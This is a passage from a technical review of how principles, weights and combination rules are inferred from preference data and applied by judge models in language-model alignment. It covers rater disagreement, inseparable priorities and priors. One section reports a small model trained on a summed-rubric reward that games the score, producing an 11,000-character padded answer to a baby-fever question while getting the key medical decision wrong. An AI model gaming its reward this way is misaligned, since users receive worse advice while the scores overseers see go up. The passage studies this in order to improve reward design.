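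Rewriting the principles also moves part of the combination rule into the list. One ICAI+ principle favors concrete details about features "except when the prompt requests brevity or a simplified format", so the preference for detail gives way to such a request. However, the published annotation prompt has no place for the user's question, while the judge model's prompt does. Unless the question appears in the response texts, the annotator can't tell whether the user asked for brevity. Some of the disagreement between executors may come from this missing information rather than from how they combine verdicts.

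### Why small decision trees can't count votes

A decision tree checks one principle's verdict at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the preferred response. It can easily represent a priority order by checking the top principle first, stopping if that principle favors a response, and otherwise moving to the next. For 30 principles, the tree needs 61 leaves.

A decision tree needs far more leaves to count votes. Suppose 29 principles all apply and A wins by 15 to 14. The tree cannot stop until it has checked all fifteen votes for A, because after fourteen the remaining votes might all go to B. Each possible set of fifteen winning votes needs its own leaf. There are 77,558,760 such sets for A and as many for B, so an exact tree has at least 155 million leaves. With three principles, six leaves are enough. Clifford and colleagues prove a looser lower bound of $2^{(d-1)/2}$ leaves for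 an odd number $d$ of principles. For 29 principles that is 16,384 leaves, which is still too many for anyone to read.

A decision tree small enough to read tends to resemble a priority order, however the raters made their choices. With ICAI+ principles, the learned trees agreed with the priority rule on 95.5% of comparisons and with the majority vote on 83.7%. An analyst who concludes from a small tree that raters check accuracy first may therefore be reporting a limitation of small trees. LightGBM, which can approximate vote counting, agreed with the majority vote on 89.9% of comparisons but was no more accurate than the small trees.

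### The same words, different verdicts

The verdicts depend on which model applies the principles. Clifford and colleagues had all six models annotate the same comparisons using the same principles. When two models both marked an original principle as applicable, they chose the same response 72.2% of the time, compared with 73.0% for ICAI+ principles. The paper's summary of its contributions gives 73.0% for the original principles, but its detailed results, averaged over all pairs of models, confirm that this figure is for ICAI+.

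The baseline for comparison is 80.5%, which is how often one model agreed with itself when it reapplied the original principles, even with sampling randomness set to zero. Two runs of one model would therefore show most of the disagreement seen between models. Excluding the weakest model, GPT-5.4-nano, raises average agreement between models to 75.1% for the original principles and 76.5% for ICAI+. The models do differ, but by less than the 72.2% agreement suggests, and refinement hardly reduced the differences.

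Models also discover different principles, as the two almost equally accurate PRISM constitutions showed. DeepSeek's list emphasized relationships, understanding the user's concern and staying in character. GPT-4o-mini's included inviting the user to elaborate, avoiding mention of earlier recipe failures, and giving practical advice on cash flow. The two lists were nearly equal in accuracy only when judge models executed them. With a majority vote, DeepSeek's list scored 65.2% and GPT-4o-mini's 60.8%. The gap is not conclusive on 400 comparisons, but a principle about cash flow can decide few conversations, and the most likely explanation is that the judge model compensated for a weaker list.

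How a model applies a principle also depends on the other principles listed with it. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave six judge models 500 conversations and 57 rules adapted from OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models. Each judge model assessed every rule twice, once alone and once with the full list. The verdicts differed significantly for 37 to 45 of the rules, depending on the model, and nearly all the changes were towards leniency.

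In one conversation, a user asks whether melatonin is safe for a ten-year-old, and the assistant recommends trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found a violation when given only the rule against giving regulated advice, but found none when given all 57 rules.

Liao and colleagues also compared each model's overall verdict on the list with the verdict implied by its separate answers, counting the list as violated if any rule was. The two conflicted in roughly 10–30% of conversations with two rules and 40–80% with 57. Part of that increase may come from false alarms. If each separate answer had an independent 1% chance of wrongly reporting a violation, 57 answers would produce at least one false alarm in 44% of conversations. This problem doesn't affect the finding that models were lenient on individual rules. When a model gave all its verdicts in one answer, it combined them almost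 perfectly, so the difficulty was in interpreting the rules rather than combining the verdicts.

An analyst who scores principles one at a time and then fits weights may be using different verdicts from those a judge model would produce when given all the principles at once.

### Whose scores go into the sum

Pan and colleagues isolated the effect of the scores using MultiPref, where four raters judge each comparison. They applied the dominance rule, which gives no winner when criteria conflict, first to each rater's own scores and then to the average scores of the other three raters. In both cases they compared the result with the original rater's overall choice.

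In 2,707 comparisons, the rule picked a winner both from the rater's own scores and from the average of the other raters' scores. The winner was wrong in 16 cases (0.6%) with the rater's own scores and in 780 (28.8%) with the other raters' scores. Substituting a single other rater's scores had a similar effect, so averaging does not explain the increase. The rule and the target stayed the same, so the whole increase comes from whose scores were used.

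The 0.6% probably makes the rule look better than it is, because the halo effect would make raters' scores agree with their overall choice. Even so, the result is a reason for caution about replacing raters' impressions with a judge model's scores, as nearly all the studies that fit weights do.

Inaccurate scores also distort the weights. In a linear regression with uncorrelated principles, random error in a principle's scores shrinks its fitted weight to the true weight multiplied by the share of the scores' variance that is not error. Suppose a rater gives accuracy and warmth equal weights of 0.5, and this share is 90% for the accuracy scores and 50% for the warmth scores. The fitted weights will be about 0.45 and 0.25, so accuracy appears to matter almost twice as much because the judge model scores it more reliably.

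Buyl and colleagues had GPT-4o apply 21 principles to two safety datasets. When at least one principle favored a response and none opposed it, they treated that response as the correct choice. Human raters chose the other response in 28.9% of such cases in the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. MultiPref raters contradicted such a consensus about as often as in those datasets when their scores were replaced with someone else's, but almost never when the scores were their own. Many of the choices that Buyl and colleagues call arbitrary may therefore come from people who read the responses differently from GPT-4o.

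### When the rule leaves the winner open

If two principles conflict and nobody has said which matters more, a careful judge should withhold a verdict or state the assumption behind it. Pan and colleagues built TradeoffBench to test whether judge models do this. It contains 4,200 pairs of short answers to simple problems, such as whether 66 is larger than 11. Each answer passes or fails each of five criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and use of a required word. A program generates the answers, so the right scores are known.

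In 2,566 pairs, one answer dominates the other. In 289, the two score the same on every principle. In the remaining 1,345, each answer is better on at least one principle. The judge models were instructed to declare these conflicts undetermined and not to use inferred weights, priorities or majority voting. In the main test, the models received only a list of five entries instead of the answers themselves. Each entry showed whether A was better, B was better or the two were the same.

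Six open-weight models, with step-by-step reasoning turned off where they had it, got every dominance and equality case right. But they still named a winner in some conflicts, from 9% of them for Mistral-Small-24B to 81% for GLM-4-9B. In those cases the models failed to follow an instruction, since they had perfect scores and a rule that covered every case.

The researchers swapped A and B to exclude choices that depended on which answer came first. The six models had named 2,233 winners in the original order, but they chose the same answer after the swap in only 577 of these cases. In all 577, they chose the answer that won on more criteria, although the instructions had banned this majority rule. No model chose the same answer in both orders in any of the 518 conflicts where the criteria split evenly, although a judge with fixed unequal weights would have done so in at least some of them.

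Deciding by majority vote across criteria assumes that the criteria have equal weights. In nine pairs, five of the models stably chose the answer that won on four criteria out of five. With equal weights, that answer wins by 0.6, but it loses by 0.2 if the criterion it lost on has a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each. The models' preference for counting criteria may not carry over to ordinary judging, because the lists didn't name the criteria and the models therefore had no basis for weighting them unequally.

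Reasoning almost eliminated these errors. Pan and colleagues tested three models with reasoning turned on, using every possible combination of five entries. The models broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts and got all 3,402 other cases right.

Better reasoning can't recover a rule that is missing. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol read the actual answers for 200 conflicts in both orders, making 400 judgments. With an explicit rule about trade-offs, it never named a winner. Without any instruction about trade-offs, it named one in 176 of the 400 judgments, and in 119 of those (29.8% of all 400) it didn't state the assumption it needed. Naming a winner was reasonable, since nothing forbade it, but someone reading those 119 verdicts would think the criteria had settled the matter. The output format changed along with the instructions, so the two conditions are not perfectly matched.

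GPT-6.1-sol also judged 23 MultiPref comparisons in which all four raters agreed on how the criteria conflicted. Even with the explicit rule, it named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments. In each of those 16, it had applied the rule correctly to its own scores, which showed no conflict. Checking only how a judge model combines its scores can therefore miss a disagreement with people about the scores themselves.

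### How much the rule matters

Changing the rule for combining principles, like changing positive weights, affects only comparisons in which principles conflict. These comparisons made up 15–20% of the pairs that Buyl and colleagues examined and 32% of those in TradeoffBench.

Studies of weighting disagree, which may be because a dataset with few conflicts between criteria leaves little room for improvement. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) held the verdict on each criterion fixed and changed only how the criteria were weighted and grouped. One alternative gained 0.27 percentage points with one judge model, and no alternative beat the simple weighted list with another. In *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026), a language model assigned weights by comparing criteria in pairs, and these weights improved accuracy over equal weights by up to 5.79%.

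Human raters often seem to prefer the option that wins on most criteria when their own scores conflict. Pan and colleagues studied HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared chatbots on four criteria (task performance; communication style; fluidity; and trust, ethics and safety), then picked an overall winner. They allowed any weights between 0.2 and 0.4, so three criteria always outweigh the fourth. This decided 756 conflicts that dominance had left open. In the 723 where the rater had a definite overall preference, that preference agreed with the three criteria 96% of the time.

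When safety conflicted with the other three criteria, raters sided with those three in 211 of 225 cases (94%). When one of the other criteria stood alone, they sided with the majority in 97% of cases. Safety may count for slightly more, but a rule that always put it first would have been wrong in most of these conflicts. Here too, raters may have adjusted their scores to match an overall impression.

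A rule that rarely changes a verdict on existing responses can matter much more in training, because training pushes a model towards whatever the rule rewards. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to give medical advice, using a weighted sum of criteria as the reward. The model's score on the kind of criteria used in training rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written criteria for whether the answer gets the important decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

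When scores on separate criteria are summed, an answer that misses the important decision can make up the points with easy extras, such as a reminder to drink water. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model produced almost 11,000 characters and failed both physician-written criteria. Grouping the same criteria without rewording them, and counting each group only if all its criteria were met, recovered a third of the loss. Having a judge model score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%.

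The grouped rule also shows that a criterion's weight does not by itself determine how much meeting that criterion adds to the score. If four criteria each have a weight of 1 and the score is their sum, meeting one always adds 1. If they instead form a group worth 4 that counts only when all four hold, meeting one adds 4 when the other three are certain to hold. If each of the other three has an independent 50% chance of holding, meeting one adds $4 \times 0.5^3 = 0.5$ on average.

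### Is a judge model's discretion useful?

Many people would say that conflicts between principles call for judgment rather than a fixed formula. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) argues that principles such as "avoid harm" don't settle in advance how to trade them off in borderline cases. Buyl and colleagues compare the problem to law, where judges also need discretion. But legal precedents develop case by case, which leaves time for review and correction, while a model can repeat the same questionable judgment in millions of conversations.

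There is good evidence that giving a judge model discretion over how to combine criteria improves results. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained models on medical and scientific questions using criteria written for each question. In one version, a formula added up the verdicts on each criterion, weighting essential criteria at 1.0, important ones at 0.7 and optional ones at 0.3. In another, a judge model read all the criteria and gave a single rating, which produced the strongest results overall. The medical experiment with Qwen3-4B supports the same conclusion.

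A judge model can get good results without weighing principles as the raters would. Buyl and colleagues ranked the 21 principles by how people resolved conflicts between them, then did the same for several models. On HH-RLHF, GPT-4o put 35% of the pairs of principles in the opposite order from people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37% and DeepSeek-V3 53%. Reward models that the researchers trained on the human choices disagreed with people less often, at 14% and 21%. These models are old now, and newer ones may be closer to people, but higher accuracy alone would not show that they are.

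Vague principles leave the most to the judge model's interpretation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses an experiment in which Anthropic used one very general principle, to do what is good for humanity. A single principle needs no combination rule because it cannot conflict with another, but the model has to make every trade-off while interpreting it. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that this could be a huge problem. A constitution this general could predict choices very well while explaining almost nothing about them.

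When a judge model applies a constitution, the resulting accuracy therefore has to be divided between the constitution and the judge model. In the Clifford study, the judge model scored 14.5 points above guessing with the original principles, and a majority vote on the same principles scored 10.7 points above guessing. One could attribute 10.7 points to the principles and the other 3.8 to the judge model's discretion. With ICAI+, the split is 14.6 points for the principles and 0.9 for the judge model's discretion.

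That split probably attributes too much to the list, because the annotator also uses discretion in reaching each verdict. A fairer test would measure how well the judge model does with no principles at all, which Clifford and colleagues did not do. Findeis and colleagues did, and found that the written principles did not improve the judge's performance on AlpacaEval's original labels. The principles did help on the reversed labels, but perhaps mostly by indicating that the worse response should win.

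Written criteria can help when they are specific. In tests by Gunjal and colleagues, criteria made judge models of every size better at picking the answer that medical practitioners had approved, and small models gained most. But a language model had written separate criteria for each question from a reference answer, so they contained information about what a good answer looked like. The researchers got worse results when they trained a model with one fixed list of general criteria for every question. An inferred constitution is much more like that fixed list.

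## What a choice between two options does not show about a person or a group

Anyone can apply the principles discussed so far by reading a prompt and two responses, but people also care about patterns across many decisions. For example, someone may want a chatbot's stories to feature as many female doctors as male ones. This person has no reason to prefer either story when comparing one that has a female doctor with one that has a male doctor, because the better choice depends on the doctors in all the other stories.

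*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models a person's preferences using priorities, which are the things the person cares about. Each priority ranks whole decision rules, and a decision rule specifies an output for every possible case. In the paper's running example, the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will hit one of two groups of people, and the rule decides which group to spare. A person might want the rule to save as many people as possible (size), protect relatives (family), and spread the harm fairly across the population (proportionality). The person gives each priority a weight, and the weights sum to 1.

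### Separable and inseparable priorities

To find out what priority $j$ implies about case $x$, take any rule $F$ as the background and change only its output for $x$. If $u_j$ is the score that the priority gives to a rule, the gain from choosing $y$ over $y'$ is

$$\Delta_j^F = u_j(F_{x\to y}) - u_j(F_{x\to y'}),$$

where $F_{x\to y}$ is the rule $F$ with its output for $x$ set to $y$. A priority is perfectly separable if this gain is the same for every background rule. It is inseparable if the gain is positive for some background rules and negative for others. It is perfectly inseparable if the gain is $\delta$ for exactly half of them and $-\delta$ for the other half.

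Suppose there are two equally common trolley cases. In each, a rule can spare a group from the east of the city or a smaller group from the west. The size principle scores the rule by the share of cases in which it spares the larger group. The proportionality principle sets a target of sparing each side half the time and lowers the rule's score by the squared distance from that target, summed over the two sides.

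| What the rule does in case 2 | Gain in size from sparing the east in case 1 | Gain in proportionality from sparing the east in case 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spares the east | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Spares the west | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Unlike size, which is perfectly separable here, proportionality is perfectly inseparable. Flanigan and Si show that equal treatment, which requires the same decision in matched cases, can also be perfectly inseparable. So can egalitarianism, which concerns how much the worst-off person receives in the long run.

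### Why the weight leaves no trace

Flanigan and Si prove that a perfectly inseparable priority has no effect on case-by-case choices. The argument has five steps:

1. A comparison concerns one case and does not specify what the rule does in the others. For each priority, the person therefore has to combine the gains under all the possible background rules into one number.
2. The person treats all background rules alike. The combined number depends on which gains occur and how often, but not on which rule produced which gain. Averages, maximums and percentiles all meet this condition.
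3. For a perfectly inseparable priority, half the gains from choosing $y$ are $\delta$ and half are $-\delta$. The gains from choosing $y'$ have the opposite signs, so they are also half $\delta$ and half $-\delta$. The combined number is the same for both outputs.
4. The probability of choosing $y$ depends on the weighted evidence for $y$ minus the weighted evidence for $y'$, so the two equal contributions cancel.
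5. The remaining priorities keep their weights relative to one another. Their total is smaller, but a different noise scale would have the same effect on the choices.

Someone who has the priority makes choices with the same probabilities as someone who lacks it, for every comparison and every link function (Theorem 3.3). The weight on the priority could be anything from 0 up to, but not including, 1 (Corollary 3.5).

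In the example, someone with a weight of 0.9 on proportionality and 0.1 on size tends to choose the east in both cases, exactly like a less consistent person who cares only about size. An analyst would recommend always sparing the east. By the first person's own weights, that rule scores −0.35, compared with 0.05 for alternating and −0.45 for always sparing the west, the worst possible rule.

The second step is the easiest to doubt, because people answering a question about one case probably have some idea of what happens in the rest. Someone who believes that the city already favors the east will see proportionality as a reason to spare the west. The priority will then affect the choice, but how it does so depends on a belief that nobody recorded.

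Exact cancellation also requires a symmetry that larger problems may not have. Flanigan and Si prove perfect inseparability in very small examples, but for an allocation task with three or more recipients, they prove only that egalitarianism is inseparable.

Their model covers language models in principle, with prompts as cases and responses as outputs, although they developed it for simpler decisions. Equal treatment carries over well, as when a rater wants a chatbot to treat a request for a joke about a left-wing politician exactly as it treats the same request about a right-wing one. If the rater sees only one of the prompts, complying is right if the chatbot complies with the other request and wrong if it refuses the other request. With many possible responses, most background rules would match neither option and give a gain of zero, but the positive and negative gains would still balance.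 Millions of comparisons from raters who care deeply about political even-handedness could therefore contain no evidence that they care about it.

### Traces that an analyst misreads

Most inseparable priorities affect choices, but an analyst who assumes separability will misinterpret the effect. In an example from Flanigan and Si, a person cares only about proportionality and wants the east spared 60% of the time and the west 40%. If the rule spares the west in case 2, sparing the east in case 1 gains 0.7. If the rule spares the east in case 2, sparing it in case 1 as well loses 0.3. The average is a gain of 0.2, so a person who averages the two outcomes will usually choose the east in case 1, and for the same reason in case 2.

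A model in which the person simply prefers the east fits these choices perfectly and recommends always sparing the east. But with two cases, the person would want one of each, because 50% is much closer to 60% than 100% is. The weight on such a priority may be identifiable, unlike the weight in Corollary 3.5. An analyst who knew that the person cared about proportionality could interpret the choices correctly.

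In the story example, too, a rater who thinks chatbots write too many male doctors may pick the female doctor every time, hoping to correct the imbalance. A reward model trained on those choices would instead learn to always score the female doctor higher.

Sometimes no separable model fits the choices, which may even form cycles. People with coherent views about the rule as a whole can therefore produce preference data that looks inconsistent.

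### People who are torn or indifferent

Flanigan and Si also prove that the Bradley-Terry model and similar models, which give each output a single score, are the special case of their own model in which every priority is perfectly separable and nobody is ever undecided. To study indecision, they add up the weighted evidence for each option separately. A person is indifferent when the sum of the two totals is below a threshold, such as when a trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. A person is torn when that sum is large but the difference between the totals is a small share of it, such as when choosing between their mother and 1,000 strangers.

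A forced choice can make a rater who is torn between two responses look the same as one who is nearly indifferent. The rater in the three-principle example gives helpful a weight of 0.45 and concise 0.40. If A is one point more helpful and one point less concise than B, the evidence is 0.45 for A and 0.40 for B, and the rater may agonize over the choice. If A is 0.11 points more helpful and otherwise equal, the evidence is about 0.05 for A and nothing for B, and the rater may barely notice a difference. The margin is about 0.05 in both comparisons, so at the noise scale of 10 used earlier, the rater picks A about 62% of the time in both.

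Some evidence suggests that people struggle with forced comparisons. Flanigan and Si examined transcripts from an earlier study in which 20 people each talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed at least one sign of indecision, and eight showed signs on two or more choices. One participant said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The signs included hedging and self-correction, which also occur in ordinary speech, so these counts may overstate how often people were torn.

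#### What forced answers do to the weights

Flanigan and Si measured the losses by simulating people choosing among candidates described by five features. Each person had true weights on the features, and the experiment used 40 random sets of weights. A learning algorithm that assumed the Bradley-Terry model picked informative pairs to ask about and estimated the weights. When people were undecided, they broke the tie in one of three ways that the model did not account for. The losses in the table are shares of the difference in value between the best and worst candidates.

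| How the person answers when undecided | Average loss | Largest loss in any case |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important priority that favors either option | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses were small, but the errors in the weights were 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. People who followed their most important priority appeared to care about it more than they did, by an average of 0.13 on a scale where the weights sum to 1. This happened in 38 of the 40 runs. People who favored candidates like themselves appeared to value their own characteristics in 35 of the 40 runs. Choices that are good on average are therefore poor evidence for the weights, even when the analyst has the right list of features and measures them perfectly.

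#### What people reveal by saying they can't decide

Flanigan and Si then let the simulated people report indecision. With both thresholds at 0.4, they compared a learner that uses these reports with one that discards them, and with an ideal version of forced choice in which people always answer according to the Bradley-Terry model. The largest possible error in the weights is 2.

| Learner | Error in weights after 100 questions | Average loss after 25 questions |
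|---|---|---|
| Uses reports of indecision | 0.014 | 0.03% |
| Forced choices, ideal behavior | 0.16 | 1.2% |
| Discards undecided answers | 0.34 | 1.8% |

The learner that used reports of indecision needed about 25 questions to bring its error below 0.05, while the error under forced choice was still 0.16 after 100. With thresholds of 0.6, a learner that discarded undecided answers had an error of 0.62 after 100 questions, compared with 0.012 for one that used them. Discarding these answers increases the error because the remaining comparisons are no longer a representative sample.

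Reports of indecision help because they indicate the size of the margin. If a consistent rater chooses a more helpful response over a more concise one, the choice shows only that helpfulness has the larger weight. If the rater reports being torn, with a threshold of 0.4, then neither weight is more than 2.3 times the other. Asking people to distinguish being torn from being indifferent added almost nothing, and the algorithm could learn the thresholds along with the weights with little added difficulty. Forced choice did better only at the highest thresholds, where people were undecided about almost everything.

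These simulations favor the method because the simulated people report indecision honestly, while real people may use the option to avoid effort. They also let the algorithm choose its own questions, and Flanigan and Si warn that the benefit may be smaller when questions are random, as they nearly are in most preference datasets. Applying the method to language-model responses would also require scoring them, and errors in a judge model's scores would make the limits that each report places on the weights less precise. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), whom Flanigan and Si cite, have already applied the basic idea to language models. They added ties to reward learning and likewise found that ignoring ties made learning worse.

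### Pooled raters

Most preference datasets combine choices from many people, so the fitted weights may not show that those people disagree. Suppose half the raters give formality a weight of 2 and the other half give it −2. When response A is one point more formal, the first half choose it 88% of the time and the second half 12%. The pooled rate is 50% and the fitted weight is 0, the same as if nobody cared about formality.

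*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows what a pooled rate cannot determine. It defines three quantities for each pair of responses: the overall lean towards A or B, persistent disagreement (how much raters' average answers vary from person to person), and the share of answers that would have been "neither" if the form had allowed it. Unless the choice is unanimous, anonymous forced choices identify the lean but not the other two. The table applies this model to four groups of raters.

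| Raters | Share choosing A | Same rater gives the same answer twice | Answers "neither" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a slight, changeable preference | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Half always prefer A, half always prefer B | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Half have a weight of 2 on formality, half −2 | 50% | 79% | 0% |
| Nobody prefers either response | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Asking each rater the same question twice identifies persistent disagreement, offering a "neither" option identifies hidden non-answers, and doing both identifies all three quantities. Repeating the question works because two different raters disagree more often than one rater gives two different answers, and the difference between these rates is exactly half the persistent disagreement. For the raters with weights of 2 and −2, different raters disagree 50% of the time, and the same rater gives different answers 21% of the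 time.

The two answers must be independent apart from the rater's stable preferences. If a rater remembers the first answer and repeats it, a passing whim will look like a stable preference. The theory applies to any pair of options, including chatbot responses, but Saravanan and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data. They used 512 ordinary labels for each pair, while most pairs in real datasets get one.

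#### When the two sides differ in strength

The even split at least produced the right average weight. If the groups differ in size and strength of preference, the fitted weight also depends on which comparisons the dataset contains. Suppose 60% of raters have a weight of 0.5 on formality and 40% have a weight of −2, so the average is −0.5.

| Difference in formality | Share choosing the more formal response | Implied weight |
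|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.8% | −0.50 |
| 1 | 42.1% | −0.32 |
| 4 | 52.9% | 0.03 |

The implied weight changes sign as the difference between the two responses grows. When the responses are far apart, each group picks its preferred one almost every time, so the larger group determines the sign. When the responses are nearly equal, how strongly each group prefers one still affects how often it picks it, so the implied weight is close to the average. An analyst could in theory use only pairs with tiny differences, but just distinguishing 48.8% from 50% would take about 6,200 labels, and real raters might not notice a difference of a tenth of a point.

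*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) gives the general result that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences. It also shows that direct preference optimization instead follows the Borda count, a voting method that ranks each option by how often it beats the others. Wins do not measure how strongly people prefer an option, so a majority with a mild preference can outvote a minority that cares much more.

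### What training on anonymous labels can achieve

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that a model trained on pooled anonymous labels gives each rater the same expected benefit that a much simpler system would. For each new comparison, that system picks one rater at random and makes the choice that rater would make. They assume that each rater values responses by a weighted sum of fixed features, and that the comparisons in training resemble those the model will face later.

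The proof uses a quantity called impact, $\psi$, which is the average of $(p - \tfrac{1}{2})\,d$ over all comparisons, where $d$ is the difference vector and $p$ is the model's probability of choosing A. A rater with weights $w$ gets a benefit of $w \cdot \psi$ compared with choosing at random. Training sets the model's choice probabilities to make $\psi$ match the value computed from the pooled label rates, so nothing else in the labels affects the result.

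In the formality example with weights of 2 and −2, every pooled rate is 50%, so the impact is 0 and nobody benefits. The impact would also be 0 if nobody cared about formality, but then nobody would have lost anything. For the split raters, a chatbot that always matched each person's taste would give each of them a benefit of $2 \times 0.5 = 1$ on every one-point comparison. The pooled data do not show that this benefit is available.

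Wojtowicz and colleagues ask what developers could achieve by weighting the labels differently. If every rater counts equally, at most one set of feature weights can reproduce the pooled rates, apart from differences in directions that the comparisons never test. Changing the mix of comparisons cannot produce another set. No such set exists for the 60–40 group above, because different gaps between the options imply different weights. If developers can weight labels by individual, and vary the weighting from one comparison to the next, they can reach any weighted average of the raters' own weights. If the raters' weights are 2 and −2, developers can reach any weight from −2 to 2. For example, to get a weight of 1 on a one-point difference, the labels from people who like formality would have to count for 80% of the total.

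These results describe which models training can produce, but not how to recover each rater's weights. A developer would already need to know those weights to choose the 80%.

The paper also fits separate weights for 2,387 raters in the Community Alignment dataset, after reducing the chatbot responses to 15 interpretable features. These raters often disagreed about whether a feature was good or bad, while people in the kidney allocation and food donation data disagreed mostly about how much a feature mattered. Opposing weights are therefore more likely to cancel out when pooled for language-model responses than for those simpler allocation tasks, and a small pooled coefficient in Community Alignment is weak evidence that raters don't care about the feature. Pooled training also left some Community Alignment raters worse off than random choices would have.

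The theorems apply to language models only to the extent that the features do. If the features omit something people care about, or if training changes the model's internal representation, the guarantees hold for an approximation. Wojtowicz and colleagues do not claim that 15 features are enough.

### Whether rater identities restore the weights

Even two answers reveal a lot if they are known to come from the same person. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) assumes that all voters' weight vectors have the same length, meaning that no one cares more overall than anyone else. Under that assumption, one comparison per voter identifies the average weights but not how they vary across the population.

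With one comparison per person, a population split evenly for and against formality looks the same as one split evenly for and against brevity. In both, every pooled rate is 50% and the average weight on each feature is zero. Two comparisons per person reveal the difference, because people in the first population who chose the more formal response once will tend to do so again, while in the second population that choice doesn't predict their next choice on formality. In general, $k$ comparisons per person identify the first $k$ moments of the distribution of weights in the population, which are the averages, then the variances and correlations, and so on. This result carries over to chatbot responses if a weighted sum of known features describes people's preferences and everyone feels equally strongly, though the second condition is doubtful.

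To identify an individual rater's weights on 15 features, that rater would have to judge at least 15 suitably varied pairs, with enough repetition to overcome noise. Analysts often assume instead that raters belong to a few types. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) reviews earlier proofs that such mixtures can be identified. Some required every user to compare all pairs, and others required several comparisons known to come from the same type of user. Both requirements are hard to meet with language model data, because the models produce new responses to almost every prompt.

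### What three-way choices add

Asking raters to choose the best of three responses can reveal a split among them without identifying individual raters. Suppose two responses are equally formal and the third is one point less formal. If nobody cares about formality, each response wins a third of the time. If half the raters give formality a weight of 2 and half give it a weight of −2, the less formal response wins 43% of the time and each of the others 29%, assuming that an extension of the Bradley-Terry formula describes three-way choices. This is because raters who dislike formality mostly choose the one less formal response, while those who like it divide their votes between the other two. In pairwise comparisons, each response would win half the time in either population.

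*Learning Correlated Reward Models* proves that best-of-three choices reveal correlations that pairwise choices do not. The proof assumes that the values of different responses follow a joint normal distribution. The red bus and blue bus puzzle from economics shows why these correlations matter. If half of passengers prefer red buses to blue and a second company adds its own red buses, the standard model predicts that the red share will rise to two thirds. This prediction is wrong because the model ignores that people who like one red bus tend to like the other.

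However, the correlation does not show whether people differ from one another or change their minds. A single rater who wants formality on some days and dislikes it on others would produce the same three-way choices as the divided population. Only repeated answers from the same rater can distinguish the two cases. The theorem also requires win rates for every set of three responses from a fixed list, so applying it to new responses requires a further assumption about how their features determine their values.

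Results for groups depend more on assumptions. According to *Learning an arbitrary mixture of two multinomial logits* (2020), choices among three items identify the preferences of two groups of equal size, but not in general if the groups may differ in size. The paper's method for unequal groups uses much larger sets of options, whose size grows with the total number of items, and few raters would read dozens of chatbot responses before picking one.

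*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) similarly concludes from research on direct preference optimization that separating groups of raters who differ systematically requires either additional structure or richer feedback than two-way labels.

Three-way choices would probably not help with perfectly inseparable priorities, because picking the best of three responses to one prompt still gives no information about what should happen on other prompts.

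Auriau and colleagues prove that a finite series of questions can identify the preferences of two people even when nobody knows which answer came from whom. The questions ask for amounts instead of choices. For example, each person might be asked what price would make a car with a range of 400 km as attractive as a €30,000 car with a range of 200 km. The answers might be €34,000 and €43,000. Each answer gives one person's exact rate of exchange between price and range, and further questions show which rates belong to the same person.

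The proof assumes that both people answer without error, that each criterion adds to the total independently, and that the analyst knows where the rates of exchange change. These assumptions are plausible for prices and distances. For a chatbot, a rater would have to say exactly how many extra words would cancel out one more factual error, which few people could do reliably.

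## What assumptions made in advance can settle

Analysts usually publish only one weighting, even when several fit their comparison data. The choice among those weightings then depends on something other than the data. Often this is a prior, a probability distribution describing what the analyst believes about the weights before seeing any choices. It can also be a penalty in the regression, which usually amounts to an unstated prior.

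### Beliefs that the data cannot revise

In the earlier list, "warm" and "friendly" always get the same score, so the choices show only that their weights add up to 2. Suppose an analyst starts out believing that each weight is probably near 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two are independent. No number of comparisons will change the analyst's belief about the difference between the weights, which stays centered on 0 with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The weight on "warm" is half the sum plus half the difference, so the analyst's estimate is 1, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to 2.39 that more comparisons will never narrow.

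An analyst who had started with a standard deviation of 0.1 would end up with an interval from 0.86 to 1.14. All the precision about the split would come from the prior, because weights of 1.5 and 0.5, which lie far outside the interval, fit every comparison just as well.

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, trace the problem to a part of the prior that they call unrevisable. Write $\phi$ for whatever unlimited data would determine, which here is the sum. Beliefs about the weights after seeing the data are then

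$$p(w \mid \text{data}) = \int p(w \mid \phi)\; p(\phi \mid \text{data})\; d\phi.$$

The preference data change only the belief about the sum of the weights, so the belief about how a given sum splits among them stays as the analyst set it.

The estimate for warm moved from 0 to 1 because warm is part of the sum, so a change in an estimate does not prove that the data identify the weight. A prior can even tie what the data leave open so closely to what they settle that the data determine both. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (Florens and Simoni, 2021) shows that a prior can in this sense identify a parameter that the data alone do not. For example, an analyst who was certain from the start that warm has three times the weight of friendly would combine that ratio with the total of 2 inferred from the rater's preferences and conclude that the weights are 1.5 and 0.5.

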